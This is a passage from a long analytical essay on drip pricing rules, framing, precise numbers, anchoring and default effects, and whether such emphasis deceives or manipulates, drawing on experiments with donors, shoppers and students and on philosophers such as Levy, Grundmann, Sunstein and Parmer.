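Several governments now have rules against drip pricing. According to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), Canada has banned it for tickets, and in 2019 its Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million for misleading fees. Steve Tadelis, one of the StubHub researchers, said in the article that he saw no good reason for any country to allow the practice. The European Union has required airlines to show the final fare, including taxes and charges, since 2008. Britain has required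 advertised prices to include compulsory charges since April 2025.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fees took effect in May 2025 and covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. It requires sellers to show the total price, and to show it more prominently than other prices, so it governs emphasis as well as disclosure. However, it lets sellers leave government taxes out of the total, so American shoppers can still overlook the kind of charge that Chetty and colleagues studied. Deceptive Design, a website that collects examples of manipulative interfaces, reports that the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024 over its hidden fees and countdown timers.

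### Reminding donors of their neighbourhood

Emphasis can also change people's choices by bringing to mind something the text doesn't mention. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Giving from Cues*, tested this with British volunteers who divided £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. In the larger of two such experiments, some volunteers learned before deciding that they would later answer a survey about homelessness, and others that the survey would be about victims of war. They knew that a computer had chosen the topic at random. Those expecting the survey on war gave £4.52 to the international charity, 12 per cent more than the £4.03 given by those expecting the survey on homelessness.

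The researchers had earlier worked with the German branch of an international aid charity, which wrote to 105,318 regular donors in 2021 to ask for an additional annual pledge to help children in emergencies around the world. The standard letter had the headline "Emergency Helpers needed". The other version asked for emergency helpers from the donor's own postcode and region, said the charity was looking for generous neighbourhoods, and invited the donor to give as part of a local team.

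The charity had hoped the team appeal would raise more money. Instead, the share of donors who signed a pledge fell from 0.28 to 0.19 per cent, a drop of 33 per cent, and the average amount pledged per letter fell by 43 per cent. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only about 230 pledges.

Henkel and colleagues believe that mentioning a neighbourhood drew donors' attention to local needs. They could not observe this in the field, so they ran a similar appeal online, telling some volunteers that they were in a group with others from their postcode area. When asked whom they would most like to help, 90 per cent of these volunteers named someone local, compared with 67 per cent of people who had not read the appeal. Gifts to the international charity fell by about a tenth.

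In the charity's next six fundraising rounds, donors who had received the team letter gave as much as the others. This fits a brief shift of attention better than a lasting loss of trust in the charity. A shift of attention is a less natural explanation for another result: when volunteers heard about both the survey and their postcode group, the group appeal made no detectable difference. The researchers use this to argue against local loyalty as the explanation, but one might also have expected the postcode to draw attention to local needs. Perhaps people were already thinking about the survey topic.

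The charity's mistake also shows that people may not know what effect their choice of emphasis will have. A fundraiser who adds "your neighbours are giving" next to the €50 on the donation form could raise gifts to a local food bank and lower gifts to a famine appeal.

### Which weighting is right

Taxes and fees offer a good standard for judging emphasis, because a dollar of tax costs a shopper as much as a dollar of price. A shopper who counts only 35 cents of each tax dollar is making a mistake. In this case the plain shelf caused the mistake, and a tag that drew attention to the tax corrected it.

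Even here, the sales figures alone do not prove the point. Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose what they really want when they can plainly see the full price, so they treat the choices people made with the tags as correct and the choices made without them as mistaken. The sales figures are also consistent with the reverse, that shoppers had been buying the right amount of deodorant until the tags put them off buying it. The first reading is better because of what we know about money, which we did not learn from the experiment. The estimate of 0.35 also depends on that reading. If the tags made people overreact to the tax, they had been neglecting it less than the estimate suggests.

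Ignoring a small charge may also be sensible. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10 per cent tax may lose only about $5 of value by buying slightly too much. That may be less than the trouble of working out the tax every time. But this is a weaker defence of a website that leaves a fee out of its listed prices when it could add it automatically, since the website creates the work that makes ignoring the fee sensible.

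The donors' letters have no such standard, because there is no agreed way to weigh helping a child abroad against helping a homeless person nearby. The standard letter was not neutral either, since it also drew attention to some needs and left out others. Henkel and colleagues can show that the team appeal changed what people thought about and what they gave, but they cannot tell from this whether donors had been neglecting their neighbours before or neglected distant children afterwards.

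The same is true of the laptop table. Suppose 30 per cent of buyers choose the laptop with the longer battery life from a plain table, and 45 per cent choose it when the battery row is bold. The bold type may have helped some buyers avoid a laptop that would have run out of power on every train journey, or it may have led them to pay for extra battery life they will never use because their laptop hardly leaves the desk. We would need to know how they use their laptops to tell which.

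Whether customers come back can be a misleading substitute. On StubHub, buyers who saw the fees late were 3.3 per cent less likely to stop using the site over the following year than buyers who saw them from the start. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because anyone who buys a ticket also learns whether StubHub is quick and reliable, and may return for that reason despite the fees.

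## Whether a number or an emphasis can deceive

A buyer who sees the battery row in bold may do more than read it first. She may conclude that battery life is the main difference between the two laptops, since the retailer would hardly have picked out that row for nothing. If it isn't the main difference, a table of correct figures has left her with a false belief. The argument that numbers and emphasis can deceive generalises from cases like hers:

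1. People assume that whoever addresses them mentions or stresses things because they are relevant.
2. They therefore infer more from a number or an emphasis than the words state.
3. What they infer can be false even when all the words are true.
4. If the speaker intends them to believe it, the speaker has deceived them.

As Zhang and Schwarz (2012) explain in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, the philosopher Paul Grice thought that cooperative speakers say only what they know to be true, keep to what is relevant, give as much detail as the listener needs and no more, and put it simply. Speakers often fall short, but listeners interpret them as if they were trying. Zhang and Schwarz add that people rely on these assumptions most when there is nobody to question. A donor who sees €50 on a web form has nobody to ask why it is there, so she has to guess.

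### What a choice of words gives away

Research on framing supports the second step well. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that responding differently to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also "information equivalent", which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

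A measuring cup filled to the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" therefore learns something about the cup's past. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result with a research team. People playing the role of managers gave the team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. When Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe a team's record, they were more likely to mention its successes if the team was strong. So although the managers' response looks like an error, they were using a clue that is usually informative.

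In the experiment the clue was worth nothing, because the researchers had assigned the wording at random. A speaker who wants to mislead can exploit the same habit. How much a listener should learn from an emphasis depends on when speakers use it:

odds after = odds before × (how often speakers use the emphasis when the conclusion is true / how often they use it when the conclusion is false)

Suppose the laptop buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that battery life is the main difference. If retailers highlight the battery row in 60 per cent of the comparisons where battery life is the main difference, and in 20 per cent of the others, seeing it highlighted should raise her estimate to 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1). But suppose this retailer highlights whichever row favours the more profitable laptop, and profit is unrelated to which difference is largest. The highlighting is then no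 evidence that battery life is the main difference, so she should stay at 50 per cent. If she assumes this retailer highlights rows as others do, she ends up 25 percentage points too confident.

Many people seem to think it sensible to draw such inferences. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", and showed them a pie chart to make clear that the two mean the same. Just over half said being influenced would be in the patient's interest, and hearing arguments for or against made no significant difference. The participants presumably imagined a doctor who chooses words sincerely.

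Inference doesn't explain every framing effect, though. McKenzie and colleagues point out that whatever leads speakers to choose a description must also justify how listeners respond to it. As far as they know, nobody has established this for the problems in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Both options are described in the same terms, so it is hard to see how those terms could suggest that one is better. The lung cancer study, in which people chose between surgery and radiation, has the same difficulty, because a doctor who describes both treatments by their survival rates has not obviously recommended surgery.

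### Precise numbers

People also draw conclusions from how exact a number is. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 112 Americans the retail price of a DVD drive and asked them to guess what it had cost the retailer. When the price came from the retailer, people who saw $30 guessed an average of $8.20 below the price, while those who saw $29.75 guessed only $4.70 below it. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices of three shops, the guesses were $7.60 and $8.10 below the price, respectively, too close to tell apart. People seem to have taken the odd cents as a sign of exactness only when a person had chosen to mention them.

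Their earlier work found the same pattern with time. Students who read that a construction project would take "1 year" thought it might finish anywhere within a 140-day range. The range was 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". In further experiments, the unit made no difference when people doubted that the speaker was knowledgeable or trustworthy. This is hard to explain if the unit works only by changing the scale on which people think, because distrust should not alter the scale.

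A charity that asks for €48.50 instead of €50 suggests that somebody has worked out what a blanket or a school kit costs. The number is informative if somebody has, but if the charity chose it because it looks calculated, it has deliberately misled the donors who believe it. It is doubtful that the trick would raise more money, since Jung and colleagues found that precise numbers had no more influence than round ones on what customers actually paid.

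Inference does not account for the whole effect of anchors either. Zhang and Schwarz cite experiments in which a number had a smaller but real influence without any conversational link to the question. One of their own results probably does reflect inference, although it resembles those experiments. Students guessed that the basketball player ranked 108th for shooting accuracy made 42 per cent of his shots, but those who first heard that the fifth-ranked player made about 50 per cent guessed roughly 33. Hearing the higher figure lowered their guesses, presumably because they reasoned that the 108th player must be well below the fifth.

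### When listeners stop trusting the speaker

If people read numbers and emphasis as messages, they should discount them when the sender has a reason to mislead. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this with 73 pairs of students. One student chose how to frame a quantity, and the other used that choice to make a guess. In the first sixteen rounds, both scored a point for a correct guess. The first student tended to choose informative frames, and the partner tended to draw the right conclusions. In the next sixteen rounds, the first student scored only if the partner guessed wrong. The choice of frame stopped being informative, and the partners stopped relying on it. Every pair played the cooperative rounds first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the change, but the change is what we would expect if framing is a form of communication.

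These students knew from the rules exactly when their interests conflicted. A shopper knows that the shop wants to sell the coat but also wants customers to come back, and a donor may not think of a charity as having interests of its own. Distrust therefore offers some protection, as in the card experiment by Altmann and colleagues, but mostly against people whose motives are obvious.

### Nudges as testimony

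The philosopher Neil Levy applies this reasoning to nudges in general, including defaults, frames and anchors. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that someone who makes an option prominent implicitly recommends it. Giving weight to a recommendation is reasonable, especially for someone who is tired or knows little about the subject, so people who go along with a nudge are usually responding to evidence.

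Levy's most persuasive example is a study of lung specialists. When asked whether they would order a CT scan for a certain patient, 54 per cent said yes. When told that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers put the difference down to bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

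Levy's account also allows for mistakes. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a few extra votes, even where officials draw the order by lot. Levy suggests that voters treat the first name as a recommendation, which is often a sensible way to read a list, but not when the order is random.

Thomas Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, holds instead that much nudging changes beliefs without giving reasons, and counts salience, order and anchors among the means. Grundmann (2021) later replied to Levy that it isn't enough to show that people could be responding to a recommendation. Levy must also show that they are. Grundmann offers several cases where he thinks they are not:

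- Shoppers who know that a supermarket has stocked its shelves at random would still slightly favour products at eye level, because these are easier to reach.
- Far more people are registered as organ donors where that is the default, although politicians and doctors have long recommended donation openly. A hint should not be stronger than an explicit appeal.
- In Solomon Asch's experiment, people who had to match the lengths of lines agreed 37 per cent of the time with an obviously wrong answer that others had given.
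- A picture of watching eyes above a coffee machine makes more people pay for their coffee, although nobody is really watching.
- A party's supporters refuse to believe that their leader has committed murder, despite the proof. A public relations manager makes him look unpleasant and suspicious, and they come to believe it.

Some of these cases are more useful than others for judging a suggested number or a bold row. The supermarket case is a thought experiment explained by effort, which has little to do with a suggested sum printed beside an empty box. Effort may also explain much of the organ donor case, since people there have the option of doing nothing. Asch's subjects may have agreed aloud without believing what they said, and the eyes change whether people pay but may not change what they believe. Grundmann also observes that framing works in hypothetical cases, where there is no speaker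 to recommend anything. But readers may treat the person who wrote the case as a speaker.

The party leader is the hardest case for Levy, because disliking a man's photograph is no evidence that he killed anyone. But the supporters end up believing the truth, so whatever else is wrong with the manager's method, it doesn't deceive them about the murder. Even if Grundmann is right that some influences give no reasons, it doesn't follow that those influences deceive.

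Grundmann concedes that Levy's explanation could fit many nudges, and calls his own judgment tentative. In *Nudging for Judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire suggest that a nudge may give people some reasons, but that it is a nudge because those reasons don't explain its effect. For example, a cinema that sells a small popcorn for $4 and a large one for $7 might add a medium at $6.50 to sell more of the large. Customers learn that they can buy a medium, but that doesn't make the large one better value than it was.

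To the extent that Levy is right, presentation can be honest or dishonest like any other testimony. He accepts this, comparing bad nudges to lies, which also work by giving people bad reasons. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation gives honest advice if she chooses those words because the rate is good for operations of that kind. If she would use the same words about any operation to get consent, the patient can't rely on her advice.

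This should also worry people who nudge with good intentions. If a health ministry defends its wording by saying that it gives people a reason, the ministry can't also say that the wording is just layout. It is answerable for the recommendation and should be able to explain why it believes the recommendation is right.

### Choosing the topic and the order

People can also mislead by what they choose to talk about. In *Deception by topic choice*, Cross (2021) imagines a driver who asks a passenger where the nearest fuel station is and drives straight past it. When the passenger asks why, the driver points out that he never said he would stop. That is true, and a question can't be false. But the question would normally matter only if the driver wanted fuel, so the passenger believed that he did.

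Cross calls this "importance misrepresentation". It means discussing a topic that would be important only if the world were different from how it is. It works best when the exaggeration is hard to see. In 2004, for example, the comedian Bill Cosby gave a speech that blamed lax parenting for the high rate of imprisonment among young Black Americans. Bad parenting has presumably played a part in some cases, but Cross thinks that dwelling on it suggested it was the main cause, ahead of police racism and inequality.

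The salesman who sells phone insurance by telling a customer that smartphones break does something similar. This is worth mentioning only if phones break often enough, and cost enough to repair, to justify the price of the insurance. If the salesman knows they don't, he has deceived the customer with a true statement.

A pattern of statements can be out of proportion even when no single statement is. Gardiner's *Attunement* gives the example of someone who keeps seeing news stories about violent crimes committed by immigrants. Each story may be accurate, and it is normal to report a violent crime, but the reader will probably come to overestimate how common such crimes are. This false belief is easy to state and to check against crime figures, but responsibility for it is harder to assign. An editor who picks these stories to create that impression is deceiving readers. A reporter who writes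 one of them is not, and neither are several editors who each print a few because such stories sell.

Gardiner argues more broadly that attention can go wrong even when all of a person's beliefs are true and well supported. For example, someone may notice women's bodies far more than men's without believing anything false about either. Emphasis that encouraged this habit could be objectionable without being deceptive.

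Word order is a subtler kind of emphasis. In *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language*, Whiteley (2024) discusses pairs of phrases such as "orange and blue" and "blue and orange", which seem to give the same information about a scarf. Speakers tend to put what they find more important first, and listeners tend to infer that whatever comes first is more important. People told that "Chen and Amir walked to the shops" generally think of Chen as the more active of the two. Whiteley argues that habitually saying "men and women" can likewise suggest that men have more power and initiative, and can bring stereotypes to mind without anyone stating them.

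Some effects of order may not be implicatures. Whiteley notes that research by Sullivan (2018) is evidence against explaining order effects by what listeners think the speaker intends. Order can also matter because people concentrate better at the start and compare later items with earlier ones. Diners reportedly spend more when the most expensive wine is listed first, perhaps because the other bottles look cheap by comparison rather than because diners think the restaurant recommends it. When material is unfamiliar or dull, people may remember the last items best.

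An attentive reader can also infer less from the order of the rows in a table than from bold type. Some row has to come first, and the retailer may have used the manufacturer's order without thinking about it. Printing a row in bold on a coloured background is optional, so a buyer has better grounds for thinking that someone did it for a reason.

### Which belief is false

Anyone who calls the €50 on the donation form deceptive has to say what false belief it causes. The experiment on betterplace.org is a useful test because it shows both what donors gave and how the number got onto the form.

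| What a visitor might conclude from the €50 | Whether it was true |
|---|---|
| People usually give about €50 | No, the median gift was €20 |
| The charity recommends €50 | No, the researchers had assigned the amount at random |
| Some people do give €50 | Yes, about 12 per cent of donors gave exactly that without the prompt |
| I can give a different amount | Yes |

A visitor who drew either of the first two conclusions was mistaken, but nobody knows how many did, because Altmann and colleagues recorded what people gave and not what they thought. Some visitors may have read the number as a request, which can't be false and need not imply anything about other donors. Others may have formed no belief about the number and simply found that €20 looked small beside it, a comparison that can't be false either.

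One way to test whether a suggested number deceives people is to see whether it still influences them once they know how it was chosen. Suppose donors to a charity give €20 on average when the amount box is blank, €30 when it shows €50, and €23 when a note adds that the charity shows €50 because this brings in the most money. Then €7 of the €10 increase depended on donors not knowing this, and false beliefs about the number may have produced it. The other €3 can't come from a mistake about how the charity chose the number, because the note corrected any such mistake.

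The test has a weakness, since some donors might give less because the note annoyed them. But the idea fits the evidence on arbitrary anchors, which had little effect on the price students put on a bottle of wine when they knew they had rolled the number themselves. The test also helps to settle what Levy and Grundmann disagree about in a given case. Grundmann's supermarket example is the same test with products instead of sums. If an arrangement still influences people who know it means nothing, that remaining influence is not testimony, and so can't be false testimony.

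### When nobody intends a belief

The final step of the argument requires intent, but many people who design forms and price tags aren't trying to make anyone believe anything in particular. A charity's web designer may try suggested donations of €20, €35 and €50 and keep whichever raises the most. She wants larger gifts and may never have asked why the number works.

Cross would accept that such a person can deceive unintentionally. I would call the form misleading instead, because otherwise anyone whom donors misread would count as a deceiver, however careful they had been. The Australian court made the same distinction about Coles's tickets. Donors still have good reason to complain about a misleading form, and the charity has good reason to change it.

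The designer may not stay innocent, though. Suppose she learns from a survey that half of the donors think the usual gift is €50, when it is €20. She could add a line to the form correcting them, but she leaves it out because she expects gifts to fall. She didn't create the misunderstanding on purpose, but new donors now acquire it from a form that she keeps unchanged because she expects the misunderstanding to raise more money. That is close enough to misleading them intentionally to count as deception.

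### The three cases

The crossed-out €80 has the clearest meaning of the three, because a shop that prints it almost certainly wants shoppers to believe that €60 is less than the usual price. The tag is therefore honest if €80 was the usual price, even if it also makes €60 seem cheap. It is deceptive if the shop charged €80 only briefly so that it could cross that price out.

The €50 on the donation form is not deceptive by itself. Donors know that charities ask for money, and they would most naturally take the number to mean that this charity would like €50, which is true. It becomes deceptive if the charity calls €50 the typical gift when it isn't, or knowingly relies on donors to assume that it is. Even without deception, some people will give more than they would have if the form had not suggested €50, and a charge of deception can't cover that effect.

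Bold type on the battery row is the hardest case to call deceptive, because it could mean that the two laptops differ most in battery life, that buyers usually ask about it, or only that the designer wanted to decorate the table. A retailer who puts a ten-minute difference in battery life under the heading "key difference" has told buyers something false. Without such a heading, the retailer deceives buyers only if it expects them to take the bold type as advice and knows that the advice is bad. More often, buyers will look at the battery row longer and give it more weight without having been told anything untrue.

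## Whether these influences bypass reasoning

A buyer who gives battery life more weight because its row is in bold may have no false beliefs at all. If she still objects, she probably means that the retailer went around her reasoning instead of giving her a reason. That is the bypass account of manipulation, but people who hold it mean at least three different things by "bypass":

- The influence never enters the person's deliberation.
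- The person deliberates, but does not know about the influence.
- The influence does not engage enough of the person's capacity to reflect, whether or not they know about it.

### Influence that never enters deliberation

The usual example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience goes out and buys Coke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people wildly exaggerate the power of such methods, but the methods would clearly bypass reasoning if they worked that well.

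The donation form and the price tag don't work this way. The donor thinks about what to give, and the shopper thinks about the coat and the money. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, including guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and notes that none of them completely bypasses deliberation either. A definition of manipulation that requires a complete bypass would exclude all ten, so it is too strict to be much use.

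A critic could apply the strict definition to one step of the decision instead of the whole. Perhaps the €50 sets a donor's starting point, or makes €20 look small, before she has considered anything. Some proposed mechanisms of anchoring would work this way. But hunger, the weather and whichever charity she heard about that morning can also affect her gift without her considering them. If one unexamined input is enough, every decision bypasses reasoning, and the critic has no special complaint against the charity.

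### Influence that people do not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In their view, a manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way that the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. They give anchoring as an example. Donors see the €50 but don't realise that it is changing what they give, so "hidden" has to refer to the number's effect.

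In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested whether people notice such effects. In one experiment with 549 students, most received a sticky note with an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935 and had to check a detail of it, such as the ink colour. All then estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Those without a number guessed 221 on average. Those who first considered whether the answer was above or below their number guessed 755, about 31 per cent of the way from 221 to the anchor.

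The students given a number then rated its influence on their answer, using a nine-point scale whose midpoint meant "no effect". Seventy-nine per cent chose the midpoint, yet they had guessed 322 on average, about 100 more than students given no number. In another experiment, people copied out either one or five pages of numbers around 4,500, then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Among the 86 per cent who reported no influence, the average estimate was 1,402 after one page and 3,110 after five.

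Some of those who reported no influence were probably right, since an average can rise when only part of a group responds. Many of these students had also only handled a number unrelated to the question, a kind of anchoring that later researchers have struggled to reproduce. Still, the results suggest that introspection is a poor guide to whether a number has influenced someone. Wilson and his co-authors could detect the influence because they had a comparison group that was given no number, but a donor can't observe what they would have given if no amount had been suggested.

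By this standard, though, much ordinary influence is hidden. People can rarely tell how much a friend's enthusiasm affected their choice of restaurant. Susser and colleagues limit their definition to intentional influence that exploits a weakness, which excludes most influence between friends. But their definition also excludes some tactics that people commonly call manipulative. As the encyclopedia notes, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases someone has tried and failed to hide a strategy, but that seems wrong about nagging.

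### Whether a warning gives people control

Wilson and colleagues later offered people an incentive to avoid anchoring and, in their last experiment, gave them a detailed warning about it. They report that anchoring was difficult to avoid even for people who had been forewarned. This is discouraging if the trouble with a hidden influence is that people cannot take account of it, because telling them about it should then help. Susser and colleagues say that once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, this knowledge "becomes a regular part of their decision-making process".

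Their explanation is that awareness isn't enough to correct a bias. People must also want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to do so. Suppose a donor would have given €20 without a prompt, but is thinking of €30 after seeing €50. If she is warned that suggested amounts raise gifts, she knows to go lower, but not by how much. If she takes off €3, she still gives €7 more than she would have without the prompt, and if she takes off €15, she gives €5 less.

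People also don't always know which way to correct. On betterplace.org, the prefilled amounts raised some gifts and lowered others, so a donor who had €100 in mind but saw a lower amount prefilled would need to correct upwards. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson found in 2010 that paying people for accuracy made them move further from an anchor when they knew which way to adjust, but not reliably when they didn't.

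Where the number came from may also matter. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, by Epley and Gilovich, distinguishes anchors that people think of themselves from anchors that someone else supplies. An American asked when George Washington became president, for example, may supply their own anchor by starting from 1776 and moving forward. Epley and Gilovich found that warnings and incentives changed people's answers when they had started from a number of their own, but not when the experimenter had provided one. A charity's suggested €50 is an anchor of the second kind, which warnings did not help with.

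### Telling people that a default is meant to influence them

Several experiments have tested warnings about defaults, which are closer to the prefilled donation form. Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, gave participants in a German laboratory €10 each and let them contribute some of it to climate protection. For some, the computer preselected a contribution of €8. Some of these participants also read that the preselected amount might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the messages significantly reduced its effect.

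Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues found much the same in 2015 with a more serious decision. People completed a hypothetical advance directive, which states what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. Some forms came with care aimed at comfort already selected, and others with care aimed at prolonging life. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose. They told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults influenced both groups.

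So defaults don't depend on secrecy, which weakens the objection that they are a hidden influence. But people may still not have been in control. Someone who knows the €8 default is meant to encourage generosity may agree with that aim, in which case the default gives them a reason to contribute more. Someone else may want to resist but not know how. Both will contribute more than they would have without the default, so we can't tell these cases apart from the total contributions.

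Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tried to separate these possibilities in experiments published in 2016. Disclosure made people think a default was more ethical but did not reduce its influence. The default effect did shrink when people had to spell out their preferences for the default and its alternatives. The researchers concluded that a default leads people to look for reasons to accept it, and that a warning does not prompt them to look for reasons against it. If that is right, a note under the €50 explaining its purpose would make the charity look better without giving donors much more control.

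### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tried a similar remedy for anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, took a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. The person with the car mentioned a friend's valuation, which was 2,800 marks for some experts and 5,000 for the rest. The two groups' average valuations differed by roughly 1,000 marks, an anchoring index of nearly 0.5. When other experts first had to name arguments against the friend's figure, the difference was only about 350 marks, an index of about 0.16.

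This study was small, and its designers expected the remedy to work because they believed in selective accessibility, a theory that has since held up poorly. But listing objections could also help if a different theory is correct, for instance by making people less willing to treat the friend's figure as a hint. The experts didn't need to know anything about anchoring for the remedy to work, because thinking about the car helped them judge its price.

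Knowledge can protect people in the same way. In their first experiment, Wilson and colleagues had 116 students draw a slip of paper from a bag and then estimate how many countries belonged to the United Nations, which had 159 members at the time. Every slip with a number had 1,930 on it. That number raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the subject, but it had no visible effect on those who said they knew more, even though nobody had warned them.

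People can therefore know about an influence and still be unable to correct for it, or be unaware of it and unaffected because they already have a good answer. What they know about the influence also matters. The students who rolled dice before pricing a bottle of wine knew that their number had nothing to do with the wine, and it hardly affected their prices. The participants who read about the €8 default learned only why it was there. Knowing that a number is irrelevant seems to help more than knowing that somebody wants it to have an effect.

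### Control over one's own deliberation

In a 2010 essay quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that a nudge leaves people free in the sense of having the same options. But they think it diminishes autonomy, which they define as people's "control over their own evaluations and deliberation", unless it works by rational persuasion. They object to this loss of control, and not only to people's failure to notice nudges, because the resulting choice reflects the designer's tactics as well as the person's own evaluation of the options.

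They illustrate this by comparing a seat belt law with an imaginary government campaign that uses subliminal messages to make people brush their teeth. A driver who buckles up has decided to do so in view of the threatened fine, but the person brushing their teeth has made no such decision. Hausman and Welch therefore think the mild-looking influence could be the greater threat to liberty. In another passage, which Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are on the face of it as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion.

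This argument is more convincing about subliminal messages than about a donation form. When betterplace.org prefilled €50, more than 80 per cent of donors gave a different amount. A charity that could interfere with people's deliberation as the imaginary government does would have got more of them to give €50. Some donors may have lost some control, but the experiment does not show how many, because a donor who wanted a recommendation and a donor who overlooked the box would both have given €50.

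Hausman and Welch anticipate the reply that no persuasion is purely rational, since even a good argument may succeed partly because the speaker has a warm smile or an air of authority. They answer that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains" between offering valid arguments and exploiting inattention. That seems right, and it applies to the charity that tests amounts until it finds the one that raises most. But the difference is in the charity's conduct. Its donor may have reasoned in the same way as a donor to a charity that chose €50 because it pays for a child's school books.

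In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated while being fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. The experiments on warnings are a start, but they measure whether an influence persists after people are told about it, and a person can knowingly accept an influence without losing any autonomy.

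### Too little reflection

The remaining sense of "bypass" allows for degrees. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He deliberately left "sufficiently" open. In his 2025 book, he prefers to say that a manipulative influence "does not respect" that capacity, and adds that no single definition covers every kind of manipulation.

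Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, counts some uses of anchoring as manipulation. In one example, a lawyer seeking damages for an injured client mentions that the company's annual revenue is $1 billion, so that the jurors have a large number in mind. In another, a salesperson uses an anchor to get more money for a car. Sunstein also thinks it fair to call a supermarket manipulative if it places products to exploit attention and salience for profit.

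Sunstein is more lenient about some other influences. A government that tells people they will "lose $1,000" a year by not saving energy is using their dislike of losses, but he thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulation, because people can still work out the overall effect. He says much the same of defaults that are open and easy to change. But jurors can also work out what an injury is worth after hearing about the company's revenue. The lawyer's tactic seems different because the revenue has no bearing on how badly the client was hurt, while the $1,000 is relevant to whether to insulate a house. If so, Sunstein's verdicts depend on whether the emphasis is relevant as well as on how much people reflect.

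His treatment of defaults and anchors also gives two verdicts on the €50 already filled in on the donation form. It should be acceptable as a default, because donors can see it and change it in a second, but as an anchor it is in the same category as the car salesperson's number. The betterplace.org results suggest that it works mostly as a default, which favours the milder verdict, but that defence would not apply to a suggestion printed beside an empty box.

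How much reflection is enough must also depend on the decision. Sunstein accepts that some decisions properly involve little deliberation. He describes a girl who cries when her mother says she will not come to the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something from them that she ought to consider, and the girl may not be manipulating her. Someone who gives €50 within a minute of reading about an earthquake may have thought about it as much as the decision requires, though a minute would be too short for choosing a mortgage.

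Without some such limit, the definition is far too broad. It would count wearing a good suit to a job interview as manipulation, since the suit is hardly evidence of what someone is like at work. The encyclopedia also mentions appeals to the Golden Rule, which get people to imagine being treated the way they are about to treat someone else. Counting emotions as part of reason avoids calling these appeals manipulative. But then one has to say which emotional appeals are reasonable, and that is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

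### Reasoning well under the influence

Each sense of "bypass" assumes that people reason less well when a nudge works on them. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that they can still reason well. On this account, a nudge works by giving people an opportunity to use a simple rule they are already disposed to use, such as taking the first option that is good enough. A company that puts fruit at the entrance to its cafeteria and cookies at the far end can expect employees who follow this rule to take more fruit.

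For Parmer, someone who follows such a rule reasons well if two conditions hold:

1. The rule is a good one for that person in that situation.
2. The person can set it aside when they see a reason to.

The first condition is often easy to meet, because nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything. Taking the first acceptable lunch, for example, is sensible. But Parmer grants that a rule may be bad if the person using it would see no reason behind it. Voters who pick the first name on a ballot would probably deny that being first is a reason to vote for someone. Likewise, few donors would say they ought to give more because the screen showed a larger number, although many might say they ought to consider what the charity recommends.

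On the second condition, Parmer imagines an employee who suspects that the company's "Wellness Guru" arranged the cafeteria for profit, which should stop her from taking the first acceptable dish. Parmer knew of no study that directly tested whether such thoughts stop a nudge from working. The disclosure experiments come close, and people in them mostly went along with the default, but a message about encouraging climate protection gives little reason for suspicion. When Leong and McKenzie gave one student an incentive to mislead another, the second student stopped relying on the first one's choice of words. People may be able to resist these influences when they have reason for distrust and can see what to ignore.

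Parmer does not conclude that nudges are harmless. Suppose a grocer puts high-margin snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, near the tills. Customers see an acceptable snack, take it, and have no particular reason to keep looking. They have reasoned well, but they leave with the worse snack. The grocer did not need to bypass their reasoning, because he could predict it and arrange the shop to use it for his own ends.

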